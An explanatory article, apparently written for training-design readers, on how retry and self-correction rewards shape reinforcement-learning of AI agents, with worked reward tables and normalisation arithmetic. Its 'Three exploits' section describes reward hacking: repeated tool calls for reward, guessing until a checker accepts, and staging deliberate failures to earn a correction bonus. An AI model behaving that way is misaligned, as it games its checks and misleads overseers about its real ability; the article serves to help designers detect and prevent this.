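# Rewarding retries and self-correction when training AI agents, and how agents exploit such rewards

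## Retry rewards and the behaviour they can teach

A retry reward is the part of a training signal that determines how an AI agent is scored when it fails at a task, gets some sign of the failure and tries again. These agents are language models that can run programs, call other software and read the output. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. An agent that solves a task on its third try has done something useful but was also wrong twice, so the designer has to decide how to score the whole sequence of attempts. A good rule teaches the agent to read an error and fix its cause, but a careless one can teach it to repeat tool calls to raise its score, to guess until something passes, or to make mistakes so that it can be rewarded for correcting them.

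For example, a bug-fixing agent might receive a bug report and a code base, and be allowed to edit files, run the project's tests and submit up to four patches. Running the tests is a tool call, which gives the agent information but cannot end the task. Submitting a patch is an attempt, because a correct patch would end the task. Any attempt after the first is a retry, and the attempt budget is four. A checker, here a separate set of tests that the agent cannot edit, accepts or rejects each patch, and names a failing test when it rejects one. An episode is one complete run, which starts with the bug report and ends when a patch is accepted, the agent gives up or the fourth patch is rejected.

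Real training set-ups look much like this. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes program repair in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets its specification. Each episode allows up to four candidate programs, and after a failure, the verifier's error message (such as a postcondition that does not hold) goes into the prompt for the next one.

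### How a score changes the model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same bug report can lead to quite different episodes. Training uses this variation. The trainer samples episodes, scores them from the checker's verdicts, and updates the model so that the tokens of better-scored episodes become more likely and those of worse-scored episodes less likely. This doesn't require showing the model a correct patch, but the model has to happen to produce one before training can reinforce it.

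A reward schedule is the rule that turns an episode into a number. The simplest schedule is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the agent solved the task. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) starts from an outcome reward. The model gets a fixed number of attempts, with a pass or fail after each, and the episode earns one if any attempt passes and zero otherwise.

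"Better-scored" implies a comparison, and group normalisation is a common way to make it. The trainer samples several episodes on the same task, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and usually divides the result by the spread of the scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled sixteen episodes for each starting prompt in *RAGEN*, a study of agents in small games and a simulated shop. Suppose the code-fixing agent runs eight episodes on one bug and three end in an accepted patch. Training makes the tokens in those three more likely, because they scored above the average, and the tokens in the other five less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the group provides no training signal. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among the main obstacles to learning recovery.

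Because only differences between episodes on the same task count, a small bonus can steer training if the episodes tie on everything else. Dividing by the spread of scores enlarges the bonus's effect further when that spread is narrow. In the standard version, every token in an episode also receives the same score, so if the agent submits a bad patch and then a good one, and the episode scores above average, training reinforces both patches. Ildiz and colleagues identify this credit for failed early attempts as a weakness of scoring whole episodes.

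### Three different things called self-correction

Researchers use "self-correction" for at least three situations, and results from one do not carry over to another without argument.

In self-correction proper, the agent gets no outside signal. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had a model answer a mathematics problem and then told it that there might be an error in its solution, whether or not there was one. A checker scored its first and second answers during training, but in use the model had to work out for itself whether anything needed changing. The code-fixing agent is in the same position when it rereads its patch before submitting it, without running anything.

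Retries after feedback are a different problem, because the agent knows that its last attempt failed. How much else it knows varies widely. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their models only a request to try again. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) also returned only right or wrong on mathematics, but on programming problems they returned runtime errors and the inputs and outputs of failed tests. The code-fixing agent can use a failing test to decide where to look, but after a bare rejection it knows only that it must change something.

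Recovery from a tool error happens before any answer is judged. For example, an agent may call the test runner with a path that does not exist and get back an error message. Zhang and colleagues measure recovery with an error recovery rate, the probability that the agent eventually succeeds given that at least one of its calls has failed. On BFCL v4 Multi-Turn, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, they found rates above 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 and around 20% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model. The small models typically failed by repeatedly making invalid calls. Comparing models by this rate requires care because it covers only episodes that contain an error, and a model that rarely errs may err mainly on the hard ones.

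### Why train on retries at all

Training on single attempts would avoid most of these complications, but it tends not to teach a model to retry well. Liu and colleagues found that models trained this way often repeat a wrong answer when told that it is wrong. Kumar and colleagues saw a related effect when the model received no outside signal. A model that they trained only on first attempts scored 61.8% on its first answer and 59.4% on its second, after reviewing its work.

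Models also often repeat failed answers in studies that weren't about single-attempt training. Chen and colleagues drew independent answers from two open models on a set of short programming problems, and more than three quarters of the failures reproduced the exact failing output of an earlier try. When the models saw their previous answer with feedback that it was wrong, they still repeated it 35.9% of the time, down from 62.8% when they saw the answer alone. Both rates are averages over three benchmarks and both models, and the drop required no further training.

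Zhang and colleagues argue that a low score makes the failed action less likely but doesn't show the agent what to do instead. An episode that contains the failure, the feedback and a successful repair does show this, which is partly why designers want such episodes in training and are tempted to give them extra reward.

### Three exploits

The extra reward leads to the exploits described below. The agent doesn't need to plan any of them. When an unusual episode happens by chance and scores above the group's average, training makes that behaviour more frequent.

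Tool-call spam is the repetition of tool calls because they earn reward, not because they help with the task.

The schedule gives the agent a small reward for every test run. The agent runs the same tests nine times on unchanged code, then submits its patch.

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested rewards for a chemistry agent that had to look things up with tools. One reward gave credit for making the calls in a reference solution and had no penalty for extra calls. With this reward, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions averaged 3.15. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and 97% of episodes exhausted the call budget without an answer. This is an extreme case, because the experiment left out the usual warm-up on worked examples and nothing else restrained the agent.

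*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) describes a reward that grows with the number of tool-call turns, up to a cap on the total, because the model might otherwise repeat meaningless calls. Rewards for good working habits can also encourage empty repetition, though less directly. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a stage of the task requires repeated fixing and retrying, and a language model judges whether this took place, the agent can mislead the judge by rerunning one test command several times.

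Not every pointless call is spam in this sense. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that under a pure outcome reward, a needless call doesn't lower the reward as long as the final answer is right. Such waste can therefore persist even when the calls earn no reward. Reducing it requires adding a penalty, whereas spam can be addressed by removing or limiting the reward for calls.

Enumeration is the submission of candidate answers one after another, or all together, until the checker accepts.

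An agent trying to fix a wrong comparison sign submits four patches in turn, using "less than", "at most", "greater than" and "at least", without reading any failure reports.

An outcome reward with several attempts gives full credit for an answer found by guessing and checking. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which deals with shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that models do this because, when only a match with the final answer counts, guessing and verifying beats giving up, and the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. The paper doesn't claim to have proved this causally and suggests a controlled training experiment as the next step. The incentive itself needs little proof, though, since a guess has some chance of earning the reward and giving up has none. The incentive is stronger when there are fewer plausible answers. Chen and colleagues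 removed all multiple-choice and two-way questions from their science problems to keep the models from guessing.

The line between enumeration and honest search is not sharp, because programmers also try things to see if they work. The difference is that in honest search, the content of a rejection affects the next attempt, and a bare pass or fail gives the agent very little content to use.

A staged failure is a mistake that the agent makes because correcting it earns more than being right at once.

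The reward schedule gives a bonus for turning a rejected patch into an accepted one. The agent has a working fix but submits a broken version first, so it earns the bonus when it then submits the fix.

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to give an answer, write the strongest case against it, rule on that case and then answer again. Their reward doubles the credit for a correct final answer when the first answer and the case against it were both wrong. A model can exploit this by making its first answer worse so that there is always something to correct, and they report that this "has been observed in this codebase". They do not say how often or under which version of the reward, and first-answer accuracy did not fall in the runs they published.

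Staged failures are hard to score correctly because they can produce the same checker record as honest mistakes. If an agent misreads the bug, submits a bad patch, studies the failing test and repairs the fault, the checker records a rejection and then an acceptance, as it did in the episode above. A reward that depends only on that record must be the same for both episodes, so any bonus that encourages the honest repair also rewards the staged one. Distinguishing them requires other evidence. The transcript may show that the agent had already run a passing version before it submitted the broken one. If it doesn't, the evidence has to come from many episodes together.

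### Four measures

First-attempt accuracy is the share of tasks the agent solves on its first attempt, and final accuracy is the share it solves on its final attempt. The wrong-to-right rate is the share of tasks where the first attempt is wrong and the final one is right, and the right-to-wrong rate is the share where the reverse happens. Kumar and colleagues report all four for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, on competition mathematics with two attempts and no outside feedback.

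| Measure | Before training | After training on two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Final accuracy | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong-to-right rate | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right-to-wrong rate | 15.8% | 1.4% |

Final accuracy equals first-attempt accuracy plus the wrong-to-right rate minus the right-to-wrong rate, and the figures in both columns of the table fit this equation. Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points; after training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Most of this improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of tasks it corrected rose by only 1.2 points, so the net change alone would overstate how much better it became at fixing mistakes.

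Kumar and colleagues count both rates over all problems, which is why the sum works. As a share of wrong first answers only, the rescue rate rose from 9.5% to 14.5%. This gain is larger because the better model had fewer mistakes left to correct. Either denominator is legitimate as long as the reader knows which one was used.

Final accuracy also depends on what decides whether there is a second attempt. In *PAG* (2025), the model revises only when it judges its own first answer to be wrong, whereas competing methods always produce a second answer. The code-fixing agent's episodes end as soon as the checker accepts a patch. If the checker makes no errors, the agent never gets the chance to replace a correct patch with a wrong one. Its right-to-wrong rate must then be zero, which is no evidence that the agent can recognize when a patch needs no further changes.

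When an agent stages failures, its first-attempt accuracy drops and its wrong-to-right rate climbs, while final accuracy hardly moves. A rising wrong-to-right rate is therefore weak evidence of skill unless first-attempt accuracy holds up. Enumeration is harder to spot because it raises both the wrong-to-right rate and final accuracy, as real repair would. Tool-call spam may not change any of the four figures if the agent still submits a good patch at the end. Detecting it requires a separate count of calls and of how many repeat an earlier one.

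## What agents learn from training with several attempts

Designers allow retries in training for two reasons. A deployed agent that will see test failures and get another chance needs practice using those failures to correct its work. Retries can also help an agent that will get only one attempt when deployed, because they sometimes produce a correct solution to reinforce where fresh attempts keep failing. In either case, the designer must choose what to show the agent after a failure. The options below are ordered from least to most information.

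### What the agent reads after a failure

With no feedback, the agent writes a second answer. This can teach it to review its own work, as in the study by Kumar and colleagues, and the skill carries over to deployment because it needs nothing outside the model. But the agent gets no information about its first answer, so it has little reason to change it. Chung, Du and Fu (2025) argue in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* that a model without feedback has a strong incentive to copy its first attempt, and that training needs careful calibration to prevent this.

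If an agent is asked to try again only after failures, as in the "Try Again" study by Liu and colleagues, it can infer from the request that its last attempt was wrong, whatever the wording. A request that follows every attempt provides no such feedback. In *ReAPO*, Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics with one retry after each failure. They found little difference between a plain "Try again" and a message that called the answer wrong and asked for reflection. When they asked for a second answer whether or not the first was right, training used more tokens and accuracy was lower.

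Agents therefore learn much the same thing from an explicit pass or fail, which is to stop repeating a failed answer. In Dao and colleagues' training runs, the share of second answers identical to the failed first one soon fell to near zero. On an open-ended problem, a rejection gives the agent little information because it rules out only one of very many answers. On a four-option question, however, an agent with three attempts succeeds 75% of the time by guessing without repeats, and Dao and colleagues warn that gains on such tasks may come from elimination. At deployment, the agent gets this feedback only if its answer can be judged, for example by a test suite or a user who knows that it is wrong. A checker that rejects a correct answer during training also teaches the agent to abandon it.

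Agents can learn to diagnose their mistakes from error messages and failing tests, but this feedback also reveals part of how their work is checked. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming problems with messages that listed each failed test's input, the expected output and the program's actual output. A program could pass such a test by printing the expected output whenever it received that input, so the final verdict also depended on private tests that the agent never saw. Showing the trained models failures from a larger set that included the private tests did not reliably help. The bigger model solved about three percentage points more of the test problems, while the smaller one solved 1.6 points fewer.

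Compilers and existing tests will usually be available at deployment, but developers often add a test for a particular bug only when they fix it. An agent trained with such tests may come to depend on feedback it won't get at deployment. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) tries to replace this feedback by having the model predict what its own program will print and use the prediction to revise the program. Early predictions can be too inaccurate to be useful, so training starts with real execution results and can switch to predicted ones later.

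The most informative feedback is a diagnosis computed from the correct answer. The code-fixing agent's training environment contains a known good patch, so the feedback could specify that a comparison should include equality. The agent then practises applying a correction more than finding one, and the feedback may reveal the solution. Such feedback is unavailable at deployment, when nobody has the correct patch yet.

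Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, give an idea of how much such help can improve results. For each of 500 real software issues, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 a formal specification that stated precisely what the repaired code must do. They had prepared these specifications with access to the correct patch and the tests. The share of issues resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%, but when the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than with none. The experiment involved no training, and the agent had the specification from the start, so it is not direct evidence about learning from failures. It does show that an agent can make good use of such information even when it cannot produce it. Ma and colleagues also screened their specifications for leaks. An automatic check looked for names and file paths from the patch, then a language model tried to reconstruct the patch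 from the specification alone. They rejected a specification if either step succeeded. Designers could screen training hints in the same way.

### Equal reward for early and late success

Chung and colleagues tested pass-or-fail feedback with a simple reward schedule. They trained Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 mathematics questions. For each question, they drew an attempt budget uniformly from one to five and told the model what it was. After a wrong answer, they told the model it was wrong and how many attempts remained. The episode ended when the model answered correctly or ran out of attempts. A correct answer on any attempt earned +1, a wrong answer in the required format earned −0.5, and anything else earned −1. The baseline was the same model trained with the same questions and rewards but only one attempt per question.

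They argue that success on a later attempt should earn the full reward, because a lower reward would discourage exploration. A model with several attempts left can try a less certain answer, but on its last attempt it should give the answer it is most confident in.

Suppose the code-fixing agent's cautious first patch has a 40% chance of passing and, if it fails, the retry has a 50% chance. A more adventurous patch passes only 30% of the time, but its failure exposes the cause of the bug, so the retry then passes 70% of the time. With two attempts, starting cautiously solves the task with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, and starting adventurously with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. If success earns the same reward on either attempt, training favours the adventurous patch. If success on the second attempt earned only half as much, the expected rewards would be 0.55 and 0.545, and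 training would very slightly favour the cautious patch, even though that solves fewer tasks.

*MURPHY* (2025), a method for training code models on test feedback, passes reward from a repaired program back to the earlier failed one, because the failure may have exposed the case that made the repair possible. In one version, a failed program gets the full score of its best repair.

The drawback is that an agent with retries left gains nothing extra by being right the first time. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write programs for graphics processors, argues that rewarding only the final or best version would encourage weaker first versions and reliance on feedback. Some evidence from mathematics supports such a trade-off. Dao and colleagues point out that the method of Ildiz and colleagues, which optimises success within a fixed number of attempts, beat a simpler variant mainly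 through better corrections, and that the simpler variant did better on first attempts.

Drawing the budget at random only partly offsets this incentive. One question in five allows a single attempt, so a careless answer there can't be retried. But the model is told the budget, so it could learn to be careful only on those questions. Chung and colleagues report accuracy by the number of attempts allowed, which would not reveal such a habit. Detecting it would require measuring first-attempt accuracy when the model has been told it has five attempts.

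The printed objective adds up the rewards of all responses. Taken literally, this would subtract half a point for every well-formatted wrong answer before the right one, but the accompanying text describes no such penalty. Anyone copying the schedule can check the released code to see whether it applies one.

The accuracy figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | One attempt allowed | Two attempts allowed |
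|---|---|---|
| One to five attempts | 45.6% | 52.5% |
| One attempt only | 42.3% | 43.2% |

A second attempt added 6.9 points for the model trained with retries and 0.9 for the baseline. Two further attempts raised the retry-trained model's score only to 53.8%. Since both models got the same extra attempt, the difference shows that training changed how the model responds to a rejection. *Kevin* (2025) reports a similar pattern for graphics-processor programs, where a model trained over several turns gained more from each additional turn than one trained on single turns.

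The evidence that retries also improved first attempts is much weaker. When each model had one attempt per problem, the model trained with retries beat the baseline on AIME 2024 (20.0% to 13.3%) and AMC 2023 (65.0% to 55.0%), tied on Minerva Math, and trailed on MATH 500 (73.4% to 75.4%) and OlympiadBench (33.9% to 37.5%). AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so that lead is two problems, while the deficit on MATH 500 is ten. An average that weights each benchmark equally doesn't reflect this difference in problem counts. The model trained with retries could also write up to five responses per question during training, compared with one for the baseline, so part of any gain may come from the extra computation.

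### Execution feedback and the irrelevant-feedback test

If an agent is told only that its answer was wrong, we can't tell whether it learned to use feedback or just to vary its answers. Gehring and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment that distinguishes between these possibilities. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are well behind current systems, but the design is still useful.

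The models had up to three attempts to write a program for each competition problem. After each attempt, the trainer ran a small set of public tests and returned any failures. The episode ended when the program passed the public tests or the model ran out of attempts. The model then earned +1 if its program passed every public and private test, and −1 if it failed any. A response without valid code lost 0.2, because models in early experiments had written invalid code in responses before the last. The +1 was the same whichever attempt succeeded. The reward also included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

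The table gives the share of problems solved on the test set. Both columns allow three responses per problem and submit one solution.

| Model | Independent attempts | Successive attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8B after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70B before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70B after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback made little difference or slightly hurt performance, and the models often returned the same program after being told about its errors. After training, successive attempts with feedback did clearly better than independent attempts. The 8B model got worse at solving problems independently, so its improvement came entirely from episodes with feedback.

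Training on single attempts did not produce the same skill. Given successive attempts, the 8B model trained this way solved 10.9% of problems and the 70B model solved 32.9%, well short of the 40.1% it reached when trained on several attempts. Gehring and colleagues also trained an 8B model to write three solutions with only "Give it another try" between them, and it too solved 10.9%. Writing three solutions per episode during training was therefore not enough by itself. The missing feedback may not explain the whole loss, though, because this version also removed the early stop after a solution passed the public tests.

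To test whether the trained models use the feedback they read, the experimenters replaced it with feedback from unrelated problems. After each failed attempt, they ran an incorrect solution to an unrelated problem against that problem's tests and showed the model the resulting messages. The episode still ended when the model's own program passed its public tests. The model therefore still knew when it had failed, and it had the same number of attempts and the same message format, but the messages contained no information relevant to its problem.

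Repairs became much less frequent, and the loss grew as the attempt budget increased, but the chance that at least one of ten solutions was correct fell only slightly. Gehring and colleagues conclude that with irrelevant feedback, the models fall back on producing a series of different candidates, some of which happen to be right. Training had also taught them to use real feedback, which lets them find a correct solution more reliably.

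The test may overstate the value of real feedback, because an irrelevant error message can mislead the agent as well as fail to inform it. Telling the agent only that the program failed would be a more neutral comparison, and running both versions would show how much of the drop in performance comes from misleading messages.

### Why independent attempts are the right comparison

Extra attempts raise the success rate even if the agent ignores feedback. If a fresh attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, *k* independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 4, this is 76%. An agent that solves such tasks 30% of the time on the first attempt and 70% within four would therefore have done better by starting afresh each time, even though it may appear to learn from its errors.

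The formula applies to one task at a time. An average of 30% could also mean that the agent always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the others, in which case independent attempts add nothing. The designer therefore has to run the independent attempts rather than calculate the result from average accuracy. Both arms need the same checker, since the successful independent attempt also has to be picked out from the rest.

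Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, shows how much the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. He gave small code models up to eight retries on short programming tasks, with no retry training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of tasks without retries and 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output, an apparent gain of 12.2 points. But it solved 74.9% when it retried from the original prompt alone. Replacing the test output with a bare failure notice also gave 68.8%, so the test output added nothing. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. At 7 billion parameters, retrying with the failed program and starting afresh were statistically tied. Across the models tested, seeing the failed program was less of a disadvantage for those with better first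 attempts. These results describe weak models before any retry training and can't be generalized to strong agents.

Retries with feedback may also beat fresh attempts only because the feedback contains advice that would have helped from the beginning. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had an untrained code model write programs for a simulated robot arm, with up to five retries. With instructions chosen to match each failure, the model recovered in 85.3% of cases, compared with 68.3% for fresh attempts. But instructions chosen for a different failure on the same task reached 86.1%, and so did one fixed set of instructions per task. The matched instructions could still be several percentage points better or worse than these alternatives. When the model had the fixed instructions from the start, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, although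 the wording of the request had also changed.

This control is narrower than the one in the competition-programming experiment. That experiment used messages from an unrelated problem, which contain nothing useful, not even general advice about the task. Here the messages come from another failure on the same task, so they keep that advice and lack only the match to the current error. An agent can do badly with messages from an unrelated problem without having learned to diagnose individual failures.

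Methods given the same number of attempts may still use different amounts of computation, since a model has to read the earlier attempt and its feedback when it retries, and an attempt with tools can involve many calls to the model. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares independent solutions with a tool-using coding agent at equal spending and, separately, at equal numbers of queries. It also splits the agent's budget across three independent runs. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, every strategy shares the same recorded first attempt, so luck on that attempt doesn't affect the comparison. After a failure, each strategy starts its second attempt from the same state with the same remaining budget.

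Among studies that train agents, *R$^3$L* (2026) makes the most direct comparison of retries with independent attempts at a fixed budget. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, using eight episodes per task. Eight independent episodes gave a score of 0.807, while four independent episodes with one retry each gave 0.928. In a retry, the agent reflects on its last run and restarts from the point where it judges that the run went wrong, so the gain combines the effects of reflection and of starting from a saved position. Further retries of the same episode lowered the score, to 0.913 with two and 0.896 with four. The paper's explanation is that longer chains of retries leave fewer distinct starting episodes to compare during training.

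*FC-SWE* (2026) applies a similar control to software engineering. Its agents got a second attempt after a failure, with the code reset to its original state. In training, one version saw the failed patch, the checker's feedback and the record of the first attempt, while the other saw only the original issue. The version that saw its failure recovered more often, which *FC-SWE* presents as evidence that this information helps beyond the extra attempt itself. But both versions received feedback in the final test, and only one had practised with it. The result supports training agents under the conditions they will face in deployment, but it does not establish that two linked attempts beat two independent ones for the same agent.

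The mathematics experiments of Dao and colleagues are more relevant to agents that will get only one attempt in use. They compared training on sixteen initial attempts per problem, each with a retry if it failed, against training on thirty-two independent attempts, and then tested only first answers without feedback. Training with retries led to higher final accuracy and matched the best result from independent attempts with 39% fewer generated tokens. Scoring each attempt separately also worked better than giving the whole episode one shared reward in the style of Chung and colleagues. The comparison with thirty-two attempts used only a model with 0.6 billion parameters on grade-school problems. At 4 billion parameters, more than half of the episodes with retries hit the length limit near the end of training, against under a tenth for independent attempts, because the first answer and the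 retry shared one token limit.

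## Working out what each sequence of attempts earns

Designers can find many faults in a reward schedule before training by writing down a few possible episodes and calculating what each one earns. If an episode they want to discourage scores higher than one they want to encourage, they should change the schedule. The test takes a few minutes and needs no model.

### Five episodes under five schedules

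The code-fixing agent can submit up to four patches. It may succeed on the first, fail once and then succeed, guess four times and get only the last guess right, fail four times, or fail once and give up.

The table shows what these episodes earn under five schedules, all of which start from a reward of 1 for solving the task. The success-only schedule adds nothing else. Halving, a per-attempt decay, multiplies that reward by one half for each earlier attempt. The attempt penalty subtracts 0.1 for each attempt after the first, even if the agent never succeeds. The correction bonus adds 0.5 when an accepted patch follows a rejected one, and the attempt bonus adds 0.4 for every attempt, right or wrong.

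| Episode | Success only | Halving | Attempt penalty | Correction bonus | Attempt bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right first time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Right on the fourth guess | 1 | 0.125 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Four failures | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| One failure, then surrender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

A designer usually wants success on the first attempt to score highest, followed by success on the second and then success on the fourth, with giving up and failing every attempt both scoring below any success. How those two failures should rank depends on the task. If a rejected patch does almost no harm, four serious but failed attempts should score no worse than giving up, because the agent has to keep trying on hard bugs to learn anything from them. If a bad patch can do damage, giving up may be the better outcome.

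Halving produces the desired order. The success-only schedule never reverses that order, but it gives all three successes the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer an early one. The attempt penalty orders the successes correctly but ranks four failed attempts below giving up. Under this penalty, another attempt after a rejection raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 10% chance of passing, so the agent does better by giving up on a hard bug.

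With the correction bonus, failing once and then succeeding earns 1.5, while succeeding on the first attempt earns only 1. The attempt bonus is worse, because four failures earn 1.6 and succeeding on the first attempt earns 1.4. The highest score, 2.6, goes to an agent that submits its correct patch only on the fourth and last attempt. The attempt bonus is only 0.4, but the agent can collect it four times. With this budget, any attempt bonus above one third ranks four failures above immediate success.

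The table has two limitations. These schedules depend only on the checker's verdicts, so a careful repair on the fourth attempt earns the same as a lucky guess. The table also ranks episodes, whereas an agent learns strategies that lead to different episodes with different probabilities. So although halving passes the test here, it slightly favoured the cautious first patch over the adventurous one in the earlier example, even though the cautious patch solved fewer tasks.

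Schedules with several terms need extra rows, because terms that look sensible separately can combine badly. Liu and colleagues give γ^*t* for success on attempt *t*, where γ is between 0 and 1, and nothing for failure. They then subtract λ(1 − *E*/*T*), where *T* is the number of attempts and *E* is the number of different answers among them. Suppose γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, with attempts counted from one. Four identical wrong answers earn −0.15 and four different ones earn 0, so the penalty discourages repetition as intended. But an agent that gives the same wrong answer three times and then the right one earns 0.0625 − 0.1 = −0.0375, which is less than the 0 it would get for giving up after the first failure. Setting λ below 0.125 removes this reversal. The penalty is always zero for an agent that enumerates answers, because its guesses all differ.

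*Lean4AgenticRL*, by Wang and colleagues, sets a wide margin between the rewards for success and failure. A solved task scores 1 and a failed one −1. Each stage starts from that score and gains or loses 0.5 if the task succeeded, or 0.2 if it failed. Before any penalties for individual tool calls, the worst stage of a successful episode therefore scores 0.5, and the best stage of a failed one scores −0.8.

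### Why a small term can have a large effect

The scores in the table are not what the model learns from under group normalisation. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known method of this kind, the trainer converts each score into an advantage, which determines how strongly to reinforce or discourage the episode:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group spread

The spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared difference from the group average. Suppose the agent solves a bug in all four sampled episodes, on the first, second, third and fourth attempt, and each extra attempt lowers the score by 0.01. The scores are 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and their average is 0.985. They differ from the average by +0.015, +0.005, −0.005 and −0.015, so the spread is about 0.0112. Dividing each difference by the spread gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45,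 −0.45 and −1.34. If each extra attempt lowered the score by 0.1 instead, the differences and the spread would both be ten times larger, and the advantages would be the same.

The next table compares this with other groups, and with a variant that subtracts the average but does not divide by the spread.

| Group and cost per extra attempt | Scores | Divided by the spread | Average subtracted only |
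|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.015, +0.005, −0.005, −0.015 |
| All succeed, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.15, +0.05, −0.05, −0.15 |
| Two succeed, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.99, 0, 0 | +1.01, +0.99, −1.00, −1.00 | +0.503, +0.493, −0.498, −0.498 |
| Two succeed, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | +1.10, +0.89, −1.00, −1.00 | +0.525, +0.425, −0.475, −0.475 |
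| All fail, 0.1 | 0, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.225, −0.075, −0.075, −0.075 |

In the mixed groups, the difference between success and failure causes most of the spread, so the penalty keeps roughly its intended size. A penalty of 0.01 separates the two successes by 0.02, and a penalty of 0.1 separates them by 0.21. When all four episodes succeed, a penalty of 0.01 separates neighbouring successes by 0.89, about 45 times as much as in the mixed groups.

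The shape of the schedule still affects the advantages when all episodes succeed. If the reward halves with each attempt, the four successes would score 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, with advantages of about +1.59, +0.09, −0.65 and −1.03. Success on the second attempt is then roughly average, whereas the fixed penalty gives it an advantage of +0.45.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, prove a general version of this result for agents that zoom into photographs. If all *N* answers in a group are correct and one of them receives any extra penalty, however small, its advantage is −√(*N* − 1). With twelve answers this is −3.32, while a wrong answer in a group that is half correct gets only −1. A correct answer with an unnecessary zoom can therefore get a lower advantage than a wrong answer. The exact figure depends on how the trainer calculates the spread (the sample standard deviation gives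 −3.18), and trainers usually add a tiny constant to the spread, which limits the effect of extremely small penalties.

Such groups are common. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the episodes in a group of *G* all succeed or all fail with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For *p* = 0.9 and *G* = 8, this is 43%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates. With an outcome reward alone, these groups have no effect on training. If the designer adds a penalty for extra attempts, many of them start to affect training, but only through differences in the number of attempts.

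When every episode in a group succeeds, this may be close to what the designer wants, since the remaining improvement is to succeed sooner. But the number of attempts depends partly on luck, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by a small spread also amplifies noise.

Groups in which every episode fails are more dangerous. In the last row of the table, the agent that gave up after one failure gets +1.73, which is more than any success gets in the mixed groups. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call the result an inaction trap. When all episodes fail, often only a penalty distinguishes them, and the easiest way to avoid it is to stop acting. In their experiments, training on a penalty with no outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every run. An outcome reward helps only if some episodes succeed, so even with one, a weak agent on hard tasks can get much the same signal early in training.

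Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested whether shrinking the extra term helps. The agents, small models playing the household simulation ALFWorld, earned 10 for completing a task and a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would see next. At its largest setting, the prediction reward could change an episode's total by at most 0.1. The agents still ended up predicting almost perfectly, while task success finished at 1% or below at all three settings tested (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1). Removing only the division by the spread restored success to the level reached without the prediction reward. Skipping the groups in which every episode failed helped only partly.

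This was not a retry reward, and the study is a single-author preprint on models with at most 8 billion parameters. The trainer also normalised individual steps, up to about 200 per group, which allows larger advantages than a group of four episodes can produce. But the cancellation follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any small term that accounts for nearly all of a group's spread. If two small terms vary within the group, their relative sizes still matter.

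### Variants that keep small terms small

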